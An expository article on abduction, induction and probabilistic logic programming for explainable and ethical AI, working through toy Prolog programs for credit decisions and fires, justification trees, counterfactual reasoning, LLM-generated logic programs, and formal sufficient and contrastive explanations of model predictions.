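# Abduction, induction and probabilistic logic programming in explainable and ethical AI

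## Three kinds of inference and what each can explain

Logic-based artificial intelligence represents what a system knows as explicit statements and draws inferences from them to reach decisions. Three of its methods are relevant to understanding an AI system's decisions and keeping them within ethical rules. Abduction works backwards from an outcome to assumptions that would explain it. Induction derives general rules from individual cases. Probabilistic logic programming attaches probabilities to facts and rules and computes how likely a conclusion is. Much of the current interest in these methods comes from their contrast with neural networks, which store what they have learned across many numerical parameters, none of which a person can read as a reason.

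An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had judged the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, had not given "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the EU's highest court then had to decide what such information consists of. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. The EU's AI Act also gives people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system the right to demand "clear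 and meaningful explanations", according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

The judgment requires an account that describes what the system really did and that the customer can follow. Researchers call the first property faithfulness, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. The second is comprehensibility, and an explanation can have either without the other. Studies reviewed in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) show that people often find a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the opposite failure in systems that turn a network's internal activity into text and check the text by converting it back. The text could pass that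 check perfectly and still be in a code that no human can read.

A persuasive explanation has little value unless there is a test it could fail. One test is to randomize the model's weights. If an explanation method gives the same output afterwards, it was not explaining the model. Even a faithful explanation does not make a decision correct, because it may accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer.

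Explanations also differ in scope. The Austrian customer wanted to know about one refusal, while a regulator looking for bias would want to know how the scoring system treats applicants in general. Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, call an account of one output local and an account of the model's overall behaviour global. (XAI is short for explainable AI, and ASP for answer set programming, a form of logic programming.)

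### A logic program in four lines

A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a computer derives answers to queries. This one is a toy credit check, in the notation of the programming language Prolog:

```
applicant(ana).
arrears(ben).
risky(X) :- arrears(X).
accept(X) :- applicant(X), not risky(X).
```

The first two lines are facts, which *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) describes as statements that hold unconditionally. Here, the facts are that Ana is an applicant and that Ben is in arrears. The other two lines are rules, in which `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and X stands for any person. The third line classifies anyone in arrears as risky, and the fourth accepts any applicant who is not risky.

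Suppose a user enters the query `accept(ana)`. The computer looks for a rule that could prove it and finds the fourth line, which has two conditions. The first line meets one of them. For the other, `not risky(ana)`, the computer tries to prove that Ana is risky. Only the third line could prove that, and it would need the fact `arrears(ana)`, which the program lacks. The attempt fails, so the computer takes `risky(ana)` to be false and answers yes.

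This is negation as failure, which treats whatever the program cannot prove as false. It differs from logical negation, as *Logic Programming, Functional Programming, and Inductive Definitions* points out, because nothing in the four lines entails that Ana is not risky. Negation as failure works well when the records are complete, but if Ana has debts that nobody entered, the program accepts Ana anyway. If the programmer had written the last rule to require proof of paid bills, the same gap in the records would have led to a refusal. Negation as failure is also nonmonotonic, which means that an extra premise can remove a conclusion, as never happens in classical logic. For example, if the line `arrears(ana)` is added, the program no longer accepts Ana.

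### Deduction, induction and abduction

Apart from the step by negation as failure, the computer was deducing: if the premises of a deduction are true, the conclusion must be true as well. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce arrived at two other kinds of inference around 1865 by rearranging the parts of a deduction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* recounts. Peirce's example had a rule (all the balls in this urn are red), a case (the balls in this sample come from this urn) and a result (the balls in this sample are red). Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. Induction goes from the case and the result to the rule, that is, from a sample to the whole urn. Abduction goes from the rule and the result to the case: the balls are red, so perhaps they came from this urn. Applied to the credit program, with a couple of extra customers,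 the three look like this:

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Anyone in arrears is risky. Ben is in arrears. | Ben is risky. |
| Induction | Ben, Carla and Dev are in arrears. All three are risky. | Anyone in arrears is risky. |
| Abduction | Anyone in arrears is risky. Ana is risky. | Ana is in arrears. |

Only the deduction is certain. Treating the abduction as a deduction would be a fallacy, as *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) notes, because Ana might be risky for some other reason.

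Philosophers and programmers distinguish induction from abduction somewhat differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) classes an inference as abductive if it appeals to what would best explain the evidence, and as inductive if it appeals only to observed frequencies. By that test, inferring that all elephants are grey because this would best explain having seen only grey ones is abduction, even though the conclusion is a general rule. In logic programming, the form of the output matters more. An abductive system returns statements about the case at hand, and an inductive system returns rules. This fits *The cycle of abductive and inductive knowledge development*, in which abduction is used mainly for diagnosis and planning, and induction mainly for machine learning.

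Abduction requires a list of abducibles, which are statements the program may assume true without proof. Suppose `arrears` is on the list, and someone observes that the company considers Ana risky. The four lines cannot explain this on their own, but they can if the program assumes `arrears(ana)`. Programmers can also write integrity constraints, which are rules that forbid certain statements from being true together. If a constraint forbids arrears without an account, and Ana has never held an account, the program cannot assume `arrears(ana)`.

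An admissible assumption may still be false. A well-known objection to inferring the best explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is that the chosen explanation may only be "the best of a bad lot". In a logic program, the programmer decides in advance which assumptions, called abducibles, can be used in an explanation. If the real cause was a clerical error and nobody listed clerical errors among the abducibles, the program will give Ana's payments as the cause.

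Inductive logic programming is machine learning that outputs a logic program. Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with birds in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*. The learning algorithm is first given Tweety, a bird that flies, and forms the rule that birds fly. It is then given Pengu, a penguin that does not fly, and amends the rule to "a bird flies unless it is abnormal", adding that penguins are abnormal. The "unless" is negation as failure again, so the learned rules imply that a bird of unknown species flies.

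### One uncertain fact

So far every fact has been either present or absent. A probabilistic logic program can put a number in front of one:

```
0.2 :: arrears(ana).
```

Adding this line to the credit program gives Ana a 0.2 probability of being in arrears. It creates two worlds, where a world is a complete choice of which uncertain facts hold. In one, with probability 0.2, Ana is in arrears and therefore risky, so the program does not accept Ana. In the other, with probability 0.8, the fact is missing, negation as failure applies as before, and the program accepts Ana. The probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds in which it holds, so `accept(ana)` gets 0.8. Each world is an ordinary logic program, so any ordinary method of reasoning works inside it, as *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) observes. The number of worlds doubles with each additional uncertain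 fact, so ten such facts give 1,024 worlds.

### Whether a rule explains itself

When a logic program makes a decision, an explanation is readily available. Tudor and colleagues use s(CASP), a system that constructs an explicit derivation for every query, and they treat the derivation as both the explanation and the justification of the answer. They contrast this with asking a language model why it gave an answer, since the reply may be made up. A derivation is faithful because it is the computation that produced the answer. But if a neural network made the decision and the program is a surrogate, a simple and readable model that imitates the network, then the derivation explains the surrogate, and how well it explains the network depends on how good the imitation is.

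Comprehensibility is harder to achieve. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, assert that logic rules are "easily comprehensible by humans", and they use "explainability", "interpretability" and "comprehensibility" interchangeably. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, doubt that being symbolic is enough to make modern reasoning systems explainable. They point to expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of earlier decades. The first generation explained a decision by showing the inference rules that had led to it, but not the system's general goals or its strategy for reaching them.

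Even a very small program can puzzle its reader. Eiter and colleagues give a five-line example in which the owner sells an old donkey unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless the owner sells it. The program has two equally valid solutions. In one the donkey is sold, and in the other it is a musician. For the first, the explanation tool xASP2 draws a tree that leads from the sale back to the donkey's age and to an assumption that the donkey is not a musician. Every step is correct, but the reader still can't tell why the donkey was sold rather than being a musician. This is fairly strong evidence that rules are not self-explanatory.

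### The proposal of 2020

Calegari, Omicini and Sartor (2020), in *Argumentation and Logic Programming for Explainable and Ethical AI*, proposed using all of these methods together to build AI that is both explainable and ethical. They would keep neural networks and add a logical reasoning engine for the parts of a system that need explaining for legal or ethical reasons. Designers would work out which parts those are and which can stay opaque. They argue that logic also suits ethics because rules can state norms, exceptions and preferences openly. Dyoub and colleagues similarly argue that ethical rules tolerate exceptions, which nonmonotonic logic can express, and that examples of ethical judgement are scarce, which favours inductive logic programming because it can learn from few examples.

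The proposal lists six requirements and assigns methods to each. One method is formal argumentation, which represents reasons as arguments that can attack one another and determines which to accept.

| Requirement | What the system should be able to do | Assigned method |
|---|---|---|
| What | Answer queries and plan activities towards a user's goal | Logic programming itself |
| Why | Generate explanations and diagnose | Argumentation |
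| What if | Reason about counterfactuals and predict the effects of choices | Abduction |
| Which | Choose among plausible scenarios by preference | Logic programming, with probabilities to meet the requirement fully |
| Suggestions | Indicate the better course in the current situation | Probabilistic logic programming |
| Reactive and deliberative reasoning | Respond to data and also reason from knowledge and norms | Inductive logic programming |

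"Why" questions go to argumentation, even though abduction is the method that looks for causes. This is because Calegari and colleagues define explainability as the ability to converse and debate about a situation, and a debate needs arguments. Abduction generates the alternative scenarios. Integrity constraints exclude some of them, and the system compares the consequences of the rest. The Court of Justice had this kind of answer in mind when it mentioned telling the customer how different data would have changed the result. Čyras and colleagues sort users' questions in a similar way but include one with no clear counterpart among the six: how to modify the system so that the same input leads to a better outcome.

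The paper sets out a research programme and contains no evaluation. Its one small demonstration, with traffic rules for self-driving cars, runs an argumentation tool and does not use abduction, induction or probabilities. Calegari and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a formal account of how the methods fit together and a mechanism for picking out, from a long chain of causes, the few that a person would want to hear about. They also say it is unclear how and where to put symbolic knowledge into a neural network.

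### Three things called "explanation"

A reader who goes from one of these literatures to the next will find the word "explanation" changing its meaning.

In abductive logic programming, an explanation is a set of abducibles that, added to the program, entails the observation and satisfies the integrity constraints. *The CIFF Proof Procedure for Abductive Logic Programming with Constraints* (2009) defines it this way, though "abductive hypothesis" is a less ambiguous name. In probabilistic logic programming, an explanation is a minimal set of probabilistic facts that, together with the rules, makes a query true. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) also calls this a proof, which is the better word. In research on trained models, an "abductive explanation", or AXp, is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the model's prediction,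 whatever values the other features take. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) uses the term in this sense, but "sufficient reason" is plainer.

In Ana's case, the abductive hypothesis `arrears(ana)` is a conjecture about her that may be wrong. In the probabilistic program, the same statement is a proof of `risky(ana)`, with a probability of 0.2. A sufficient reason consists of values already on file, so it involves no conjecture about Ana. If "in arrears" and "income under €1,500" are a sufficient reason for a model's refusal, changing Ana's age or address cannot change the prediction. This is a certainty about the model, so it holds even if the file is wrong.

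The shared vocabulary does have a basis. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that a sufficient reason is formally a special case of logic-based abduction, with the trained model as the background theory, the input's feature values as the possible assumptions and the prediction as the observation. The probabilistic sense is also linked to abduction through probabilistic abduction, which *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework* (2026) traces to work by David Poole in 1993. In inductive logic programming, "hypothesis" means the whole set of learned rules, whereas an abductive hypothesis is usually a few assumptions about a single case.

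## Abduction from a knowledge base

In the credit program, the computer could explain Ana's risk rating only by assuming `arrears(ana)`, one of the statements the programmer had listed in advance. According to *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026), Kakas and Mancarella introduced the general framework for this, abductive logic programming. *Abduction with Probabilistic Logic Programming under the Distribution Semantics* (Azzolini, Bellodi and colleagues, 2021) defines an abductive logic program as a triple (P, IC, A), where P is a logic program, IC is a set of integrity constraints and A is the set of abducibles, the statements that the program may assume. No abducible may appear on the left-hand side of a rule in P, so the program cannot prove an abducible and can only assume it.

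An abductive hypothesis for an observation q is a subset Δ of the abducibles A such that the program P and Δ together entail q (P ∪ Δ ⊨ q) and violate no constraint in IC. Every abducible outside Δ is treated as false.

### Finding what started a fire

Azzolini and colleagues illustrate the definition with a program about a fire on a lawn:

```
fire :- spark, not wet.
wet :- grass_is_wet.
spark :- flint.
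spark :- lighter.
:- lighter, not wet.
```

The abducibles are `lighter`, `flint` and `grass_is_wet`. A line with nothing to the left of `:-` is an integrity constraint, so the last line rules out a lighter on ground that is not wet. When someone observes a fire, the program searches for an explanation in four steps.

1. It reasons backwards from the observation. Only one rule concludes `fire`, and that rule needs a spark and needs `wet` to fail.
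2. It collects abducibles. A spark can come from a lighter or from a flint, and no rule leads further back from either, so each becomes a candidate. Only wet grass could make `wet` true, so both candidates depend on `grass_is_wet` staying false.
3. It checks the constraints. The candidate {lighter} needs dry ground, which is exactly what the last line forbids in combination with a lighter. The candidate {flint} passes.
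4. It discards any set that contains a smaller successful one. Here there is nothing to discard. Without the constraint, though, {flint}, {lighter} and {flint, lighter} would all produce a fire, and the search would drop the pair because either member is enough.

Three abducibles have eight subsets, and only {flint} works. A backward search doesn't need to try them all, because it visits only the rules that the observation leads to. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, note that this shortcut is sound only under a semantics in which the truth of a query depends on nothing but the rules reachable from it.

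Tudor and colleagues show that the system s(CASP) expresses an abducible as a pair of rules: `flint` holds unless `neg_flint` does, and `neg_flint` holds unless `flint` does. This loop gives the program one solution with a flint and one without, and s(CASP) answers the query for `fire` with the solution in which `fire` holds.

The lighter constraint also shows why the meaning of a constraint matters. If it records a physical fact, such as that the only lighter in the house works only in a damp garden, excluding the lighter is correct. But if it records a house rule against using lighters on dry grass, the program rules out the most likely cause because it was forbidden. Constraints in a diagnostic program must rule out only what cannot happen, not what people ought not to do.

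### The cost of searching and the problem of choosing

Eiter and Gottlob proved in 1995 that abduction is very hard in general. When the knowledge base consists of arbitrary propositional formulas, deciding whether any hypothesis exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, according to *Complexity of Propositional Abduction for Restricted Sets of Boolean Functions*. Most theorists believe that such problems, which are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, are harder than NP-complete ones. The extra difficulty arises because, for each set of assumptions it guesses, the solver has to check that the observation follows in every case the formulas leave open. In a program like the one about the fire, checking a single guess is quick, but the number of possible guesses makes the problem hard, since thirty abducibles have more than a billion subsets.

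A search may also return too many hypotheses. Without its constraint, the fire program returns both a flint and a lighter as explanations, with no basis for choosing between them. Requiring minimality does not always select the smallest hypothesis. If {a} and {b, c} both explain an observation, both are minimal, because neither contains the other. A single far-fetched assumption can also be less believable than two ordinary ones. Pereira and Saptawijaya treat the choice as a pragmatic matter, which programmers can settle with further constraints or explicit preferences. Azzolini and colleagues instead attach probabilities to the program and look for the hypothesis that makes the observation and the constraints most probable. Where the choice decides who gets the blame, it would often be wiser to report all the minimal hypotheses and look for evidence that distinguishes them.

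### Justification trees

Once the program has a hypothesis, it can show how the observation follows from it. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, made s(CASP) print its derivation as an indented tree in simple English, with "because" in place of `:-` and "there is no evidence that" in place of `not`. Leaving out the constraint check and some auxiliary lines, a tree in that style for the fire looks like this:

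```
fire holds, because
    spark holds, because
        it is assumed that flint holds, and
    there is no evidence that wet holds, because
        there is no evidence that grass_is_wet holds.
```

The tree separates what the program derived from what it assumed, and marks where the conclusion depends on missing evidence. s(CASP) produces the lines about missing evidence by first generating a "dual" for every rule, which describes how the rule can fail. Under the dual of the first fire rule, there is no fire if there is no spark, or if there is a spark but the ground is wet. A negative conclusion therefore has its own derivation, so a user can ask why something did not happen. Programmers can also attach their own sentences to the statements to make the tree read less like code.

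Arias and colleagues tried this on a program that recommends treatments for chronic heart failure and encodes nearly 80 pages of medical rules. For one patient, s(CASP) justified the choice of ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs, by citing the stage of the disease and a measurement showing that the heart pumps weakly. It also listed conditions it had found no evidence of, including pregnancy and a history of angioedema, a dangerous swelling. A doctor would most want to check these, because negation as failure treats a condition nobody asked the patient about the same as one the patient said they didn't have.

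The query took 340 milliseconds without the trees, and printing them added at most 15%. The explanation tool xclingo needed 1 minute 53 seconds for the same query, because it works through complete solutions and the program has 1,024 of them, most differing only in treatments irrelevant to the query. This is one query on one program, both chosen by Arias and colleagues, but the reason for the gap applies generally, since a system that starts from the query can ignore the parts of a program that are irrelevant to it.

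Other ways of explaining answer sets, the solutions of a program in answer set programming, come from different intellectual traditions. Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, trace them to causal reasoning, argumentation, databases and the execution of Prolog programs. The differences are easiest to see in how each approach handles a condition with `not` in it:

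| Approach | What the user gets | What happens to a "not" condition |
|---|---|---|
| s(CASP) | A tree for one query | It derives the condition if the query needs it |
| Off-line justifications | A graph that labels statements true or false | It traces some conditions further and marks others as assumed |
| LABAS | A graph of arguments that support or attack one another | It explains every such condition |
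| Causal graphs | A graph of joint and alternative causes | It takes the condition as an assumption |
| xclingo | A graph of the rules that support a statement | It leaves the condition out |

For the heart patient, xclingo's output would omit the absence of angioedema. LABAS, by contrast, may give too much detail, according to Arias and colleagues. Another approach, why-not provenance, reports how the program would have to change for a statement to become true or false.

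A tree in s(CASP)'s style would not show the owner of the burnt lawn that the lighter was a serious candidate until a constraint eliminated it. To learn that, the owner would have to ask a contrastive question, such as why the explanation is a flint and not a lighter. Eiter and colleagues describe a method that answers such questions by looking for a program as similar as possible to the original in which the alternative holds, and then reporting what had to change. For example, once a constraint that bars donkeys over 21 from being musicians is added to their donkey program, the 25-year-old donkey must be sold. The contrastive explanation then identifies the age limit as the rule whose removal would have allowed the donkey to be a musician.

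Preferences are harder to explain. In answer set programming, programmers typically express them as weak constraints, which penalize a solution instead of forbidding it. Eiter and colleagues found no method designed to explain why a solution is the best one, although a user can find out indirectly by asking why no solution has a lower penalty. Of the eight tools whose language support they compared, only DWASP, a debugger, accepts weak constraints. A system that selects its hypothesis by preference can thus show how the hypothesis leads to the observation much more easily than it can show why it chose that hypothesis over the others.

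### Answering "what if"

Pereira and Saptawijaya give a procedure for the kind of "what if" answer that the Court of Justice had in mind for refused customers. They adapted it from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and they use it to tell whether a harm was a means to a goal or a side effect. Their example is another fire, this time in a forest:

```
fire :- barbecue, dry_leaves.
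fire :- not barbecue, lightning, dry_leaves, leaves_on_ground.
lightning :- storm.
leaves_on_ground :- storm.
dry_leaves.
```

The abducibles are `storm` and `barbecue`. There was lightning, there were leaves on the ground, and the forest burned. Would it have burned without the lightning?

First, the program abduces the background by finding a hypothesis that explains everything observed, in this case a storm and no barbecue. Next, it changes the fact in question by switching off the rule that produces lightning, but keeps the storm. Finally, it derives that the forest would not have burned, because neither rule for fire applies without lightning or a barbecue.

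Leaving the storm in place matters because if the program had removed it to get rid of the lightning, the leaves would also have stayed on the trees, and the answer would have been about a calm day. The first step, abducing the background, matters even more. The observations are equally compatible with a storm together with a barbecue, in which case the forest burns with or without lightning. Two people can therefore agree on every rule and observed fact and still get opposite answers to a "what if" question, because they abduced different backgrounds. The risk is smaller for a credit decision made by a logic program, since the values the rules used are on file. There is little to abduce, and the system only has to change a value and run the rules again.

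The procedure also assumes that rules run from causes to effects. An earlier paper with the same main title, *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025), shows that abductive logic programs without integrity constraints give rise to causal models, so interventions like switching off the lightning make sense in them. But a programmer interested only in diagnosis could just as well have written `storm :- lightning`, since lightning is good evidence of a storm. Under that rule, switching off the lightning would also remove the storm.

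### Who writes the rules

An abductive hypothesis can be no better than the rules and vocabulary behind it. The solver can't propose a cause that nobody listed, like the clerical error in Ana's case, and the justification tree for its wrong answer will show no error. It also can't connect the evidence to the conclusion if the rules omit some obvious piece of background knowledge. Someone has to encode all this knowledge, which for the heart failure program meant nearly 80 pages. Researchers have recently been using language models to do this.

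Legal texts are a natural test because the rules already exist in prose. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) compares three ways of having a model turn 20 traffic rules into Prolog. Translating the ordinary wording directly gave 12 correct programs, and going through Logical English, a restricted form of English, gave 11. The paper's own method, which first restructures each rule in stages, gave 15. A difference of three or four rules is weak evidence that the staged method is better. The more telling result is that all three methods failed on three of the 20 rules. In tax law, results depended heavily on the model. In one setting of *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), models had to translate both the statute and the case without worked examples. The smaller models solved at most a handful of cases, while OpenAI's o3 did better in this setting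 than in any other the paper tried.

Models do much better when they can run the programs they write. *ASP-Bench* (2026) cites a best reported accuracy of 58.5% on an earlier set of 200 answer set programming problems. On its own benchmark, a model that could revise its programs in response to feedback solved every problem. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, studied what this kind of revision corrects. A solver runs the model's program, and the model reads the output and decides whether to accept the result or rewrite the program. Revision raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0% across five models and a range of puzzles, planning tasks and reasoning problems.

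The loop mostly removed syntax errors. On the three sets of logic puzzles and sudokus, the number of programs that failed to compile fell from 360 to 18. The number that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from 117 to 127, probably because syntax errors had been hiding flaws in the logic. A solver can detect a missing bracket but cannot detect that a program describes the wrong problem. The language model had to make that judgement, and it was unreliable. Among the programs that the models approved, the share with wrong answers ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones surely make fewer mistakes. But a program with a logical flaw is worse for explanation than one that crashes, because it produces a tidy derivation of a false conclusion.

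Ishay and Lee also found a reason to have models write logic programs rather than another formal language. When they replaced answer set programming with a solver based on classical logic, accuracy on one test of rules with exceptions fell from 92.9% to 35.8%, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing. Classical logic has no direct way to express "unless shown otherwise", and the models mostly answered "unknown".

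One safeguard is to check generated rules against cases with known answers. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about statutes and other written rules, keeps a Prolog translation only if it runs and gives the right answer, allows one retry, and discards the rest. This is sensible for a benchmark but less reassuring for a rule base used in real decisions, because wrong rules can give the right answer in a particular case, and a new applicant's case has no known answer to check against. A rule base has an advantage over a neural network if a lawyer reads the rules, because the lawyer could catch errors that the test cases miss.

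### Letting a model supply the assumptions

Language models can also do part of the abduction by proposing assumptions that nobody listed in advance. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ARGOS, which starts from premises that neither prove nor refute the statement in question. A solver finds the simple statements that the premises imply. The language model then proposes a rule that derives a new statement from one or two of these, and scores how likely the rule is to be common sense and how relevant it is. If both scores exceed 0.3, ARGOS adds the rule to the premises and the solver tries again.

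The ARGOS example comes from a children's reading exercise, which asks whether the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. The text doesn't include how white affects sunlight, so a solver using only the text can only answer "unknown". ARGOS could add that a white coat reflects the sun and that what reflects the sun does not absorb it. The solver can then show that the statement is false.

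On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people, a small Llama model reached 81% accuracy with ARGOS, compared with 71% for a majority vote over 20 of the model's own answers. On a set of puzzles about family relations, a larger Llama model with ARGOS corrected 112 answers that the vote had got wrong, but got 35 wrong that the vote had got right. Most of these tests left out problems that had been mistranslated into logic. Including those problems lowered accuracy from 80% to 78% on FOLIO and from 82% to 73% on a messier set of reading comprehension questions.

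ARGOS gives some answers without a proof, which is a weakness in explanation that these scores do not measure. This happens because it also polls the language model at every round and accepts the majority answer if agreement is high enough. Cotnareanu and colleagues also define "common sense" as whatever a language model rates as true without any context. The integrity constraints and list of abducibles in a hand-written program at least reflect what a person was prepared to defend.

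ARGOS also assumes that common sense is consistent, in which case the answer can't depend on which commonsense rules the model adds. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) argues that not everyone would fill the gaps in the same way. Its method has a language model generate many sets of beliefs that people might plausibly hold, uses a solver to find what follows from each, and counts a statement as true if more people would conclude that it is true than false. This treats disagreement more realistically, but the result becomes a forecast of opinion, so a customer who asks why a company considers her risky would learn what most people would have assumed about her.

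*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) also tests whether models keep their explanations minimal. It gives them several small worlds in which the facts violate a general rule, and asks for a definition of the exceptions that restores consistency in every world with as few exceptions as possible. Among the models that usually produced valid definitions, even the strongest allowed about 1 to 1.5 more exceptions per world than necessary. On new worlds, the main problem in two versions of the task was that the definitions allowed even more unnecessary exceptions. In the third version, definitions that had worked on the original worlds often failed outright.

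## Sufficient reasons for a trained model's prediction

A sufficient reason, unlike an abductive hypothesis, involves no conjecture. The researcher has the complete model, the input and the prediction, and a solver can prove from the model which parts of the input were enough to produce that prediction.

Suppose a model f assigns class c to an input v. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define two kinds of explanation:

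- A set S of features is sufficient if every input that has the same values as v on S also gets class c. In symbols, for all x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, then f(x) = c. A sufficient reason (AXp) is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any feature.
- A set T of features is contrastive if changing only features in T can alter the prediction. In symbols, there is an x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside T, and f(x) ≠ c. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a contrastive set with no smaller contrastive set inside it.

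An abductive explanation (AXp) gives a reason for the model's prediction, and a contrastive explanation (CXp) shows what could change it. A CXp guarantees only that at least one combination of new values for its features would change the prediction.

### One approval with two reasons

Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant if (x1 and x2) or x3, where x1 means a steady income, x2 means no arrears and x3 means a guarantor. An applicant with all three has the input (1,1,1), so the model approves them.

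The guarantor is enough for approval, so {x3} is an AXp. A steady income and no arrears are also enough together, but neither is enough alone, because the model would refuse an applicant with only the first, (1,0,0), or only the second, (0,1,0). The other AXp is therefore {x1, x2}. To be refused, this applicant would have to lose the guarantor and either lose the steady income or fall into arrears, so the CXps are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}.

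Each of these two families determines the other through its minimal hitting sets. A hitting set of a family shares at least one member with every set in the family, and it is minimal if no proper subset of it does. To hit both AXps, a set must contain x3 and either x1 or x2, so the minimal hitting sets are the two CXps. To hit both CXps, a set must contain either x3 or both x1 and x2, so the minimal hitting sets are the two AXps.

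For every classifier, a CXp has to overlap with every AXp, because the prediction stays the same if a change leaves all the features of some AXp untouched. Conversely, an AXp has to hold fixed at least one feature of every CXp, or the change that the CXp describes would still be possible. Algorithms that list all the explanations of a prediction rely on this duality, because each AXp they find narrows down the possible CXps and vice versa.

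### Finding a reason by deletion

The standard algorithm starts with all the features and tries to delete each one in turn. If the remaining features still guarantee the prediction, the deletion is permanent. Otherwise the feature stays. For the approved applicant, two orders give two different answers:

| Order | First test | Second test | Third test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | Delete x1, since x2 and x3 guarantee approval | Delete x2, since x3 guarantees approval | Keep x3, since nothing else is left | {x3} |
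| x3, x1, x2 | Delete x3, since x1 and x2 guarantee approval | Keep x1, since x2 is not enough | Keep x2, since x1 is not enough | {x1, x2} |

Both answers are correct. In the first, the applicant is approved because of a guarantor, and in the second, because of sound finances. The difference matters more for a refusal. If a refusal had two sufficient reasons and only one included the applicant's age, a lender could avoid showing that reason by testing age first.

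The order also affects the length of the reasons. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) compared several orders on a small network that classifies photographs of traffic signs. For the same photographs, one order gave reasons averaging 737 pixels and another gave reasons averaging 352.

The algorithm needs only one pass through the features because every subset of an insufficient set is also insufficient. If removing a feature would make the current set insufficient, removing it later from a smaller set would too.

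Each test is a call to a solver. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* shows how this works for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The program translates every path through every tree into an if-then formula, such as "if age is at least 30 and income is below 50,000, this tree outputs 1". It adds the feature values that are still fixed and the negation of the prediction. The solver searches for an input that satisfies all of these conditions. If no such input exists, the fixed features guarantee the prediction and the feature stays deleted. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample. When the algorithm tries to delete x1 in the second order above, for instance, the counterexample is an applicant with a clean record but no steady income and no guarantor.

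Neural network verifiers often work with bounds on neurons' values. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy network with three inputs between 0 and 1. On the input (0,1,1), the score is 15 for class 1 and 46 for class 2, so the network predicts class 2. To test whether the second and third inputs are sufficient for this prediction, the verifier lets the first range from 0 to 1 and bounds each neuron's value. The score for class 1 then lies between 15 and 22, and the score for class 2 between 46 and 55. These ranges do not overlap, so the network predicts class 2 whatever the first input is, and the other two inputs are sufficient. In larger networks the bounds are usually looser than the true ranges, so an overlap may mean only that the test was inconclusive.

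### How the cost depends on the model

A user may want any minimal reason or the smallest one there is. In the lender's model {x1, x2} is minimal, but {x3} is smaller. Finding the smallest is generally harder, according to the results that Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) collect in *Unifying Formal Explanations*:

| Model | Any minimal sufficient reason | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest contrastive explanation |
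|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Boosted trees and other tree ensembles | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | One NP-complete query per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's prediction is at the same level of complexity, Σ₂ᵖ, as abduction from arbitrary formulas, because in both problems the solver has to check each candidate explanation against every possible case.

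These are worst cases, and models of tabular data are often much easier to explain. Ignatiev and colleagues used a laptop to explain 3,755 predictions on 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features each. For boosted trees, the median time to find an AXp was 0.27 seconds, and the average AXp had 9 features. For small neural networks with at most 1,121 parameters, the median time was 0.08 seconds, but the average AXp had almost 20 features, on datasets that averaged 27 features. The CXps were far shorter, with a median of one feature for both kinds of model. A company that scores customers with boosted trees therefore has no technical reason to withhold such explanations.

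The CXp is closer to what a refused customer wants to know, but it guarantees too little to act on. For example, the model refuses an applicant with a steady income, arrears and no guarantor, (1,0,0). Both {x2} and {x3} are CXps, so either clearing the arrears or finding a guarantor would lead to approval. Finding a guarantor is the safer advice because it leads to approval whatever happens to the applicant's income and arrears, whereas clearing the arrears works only if the income stays steady.

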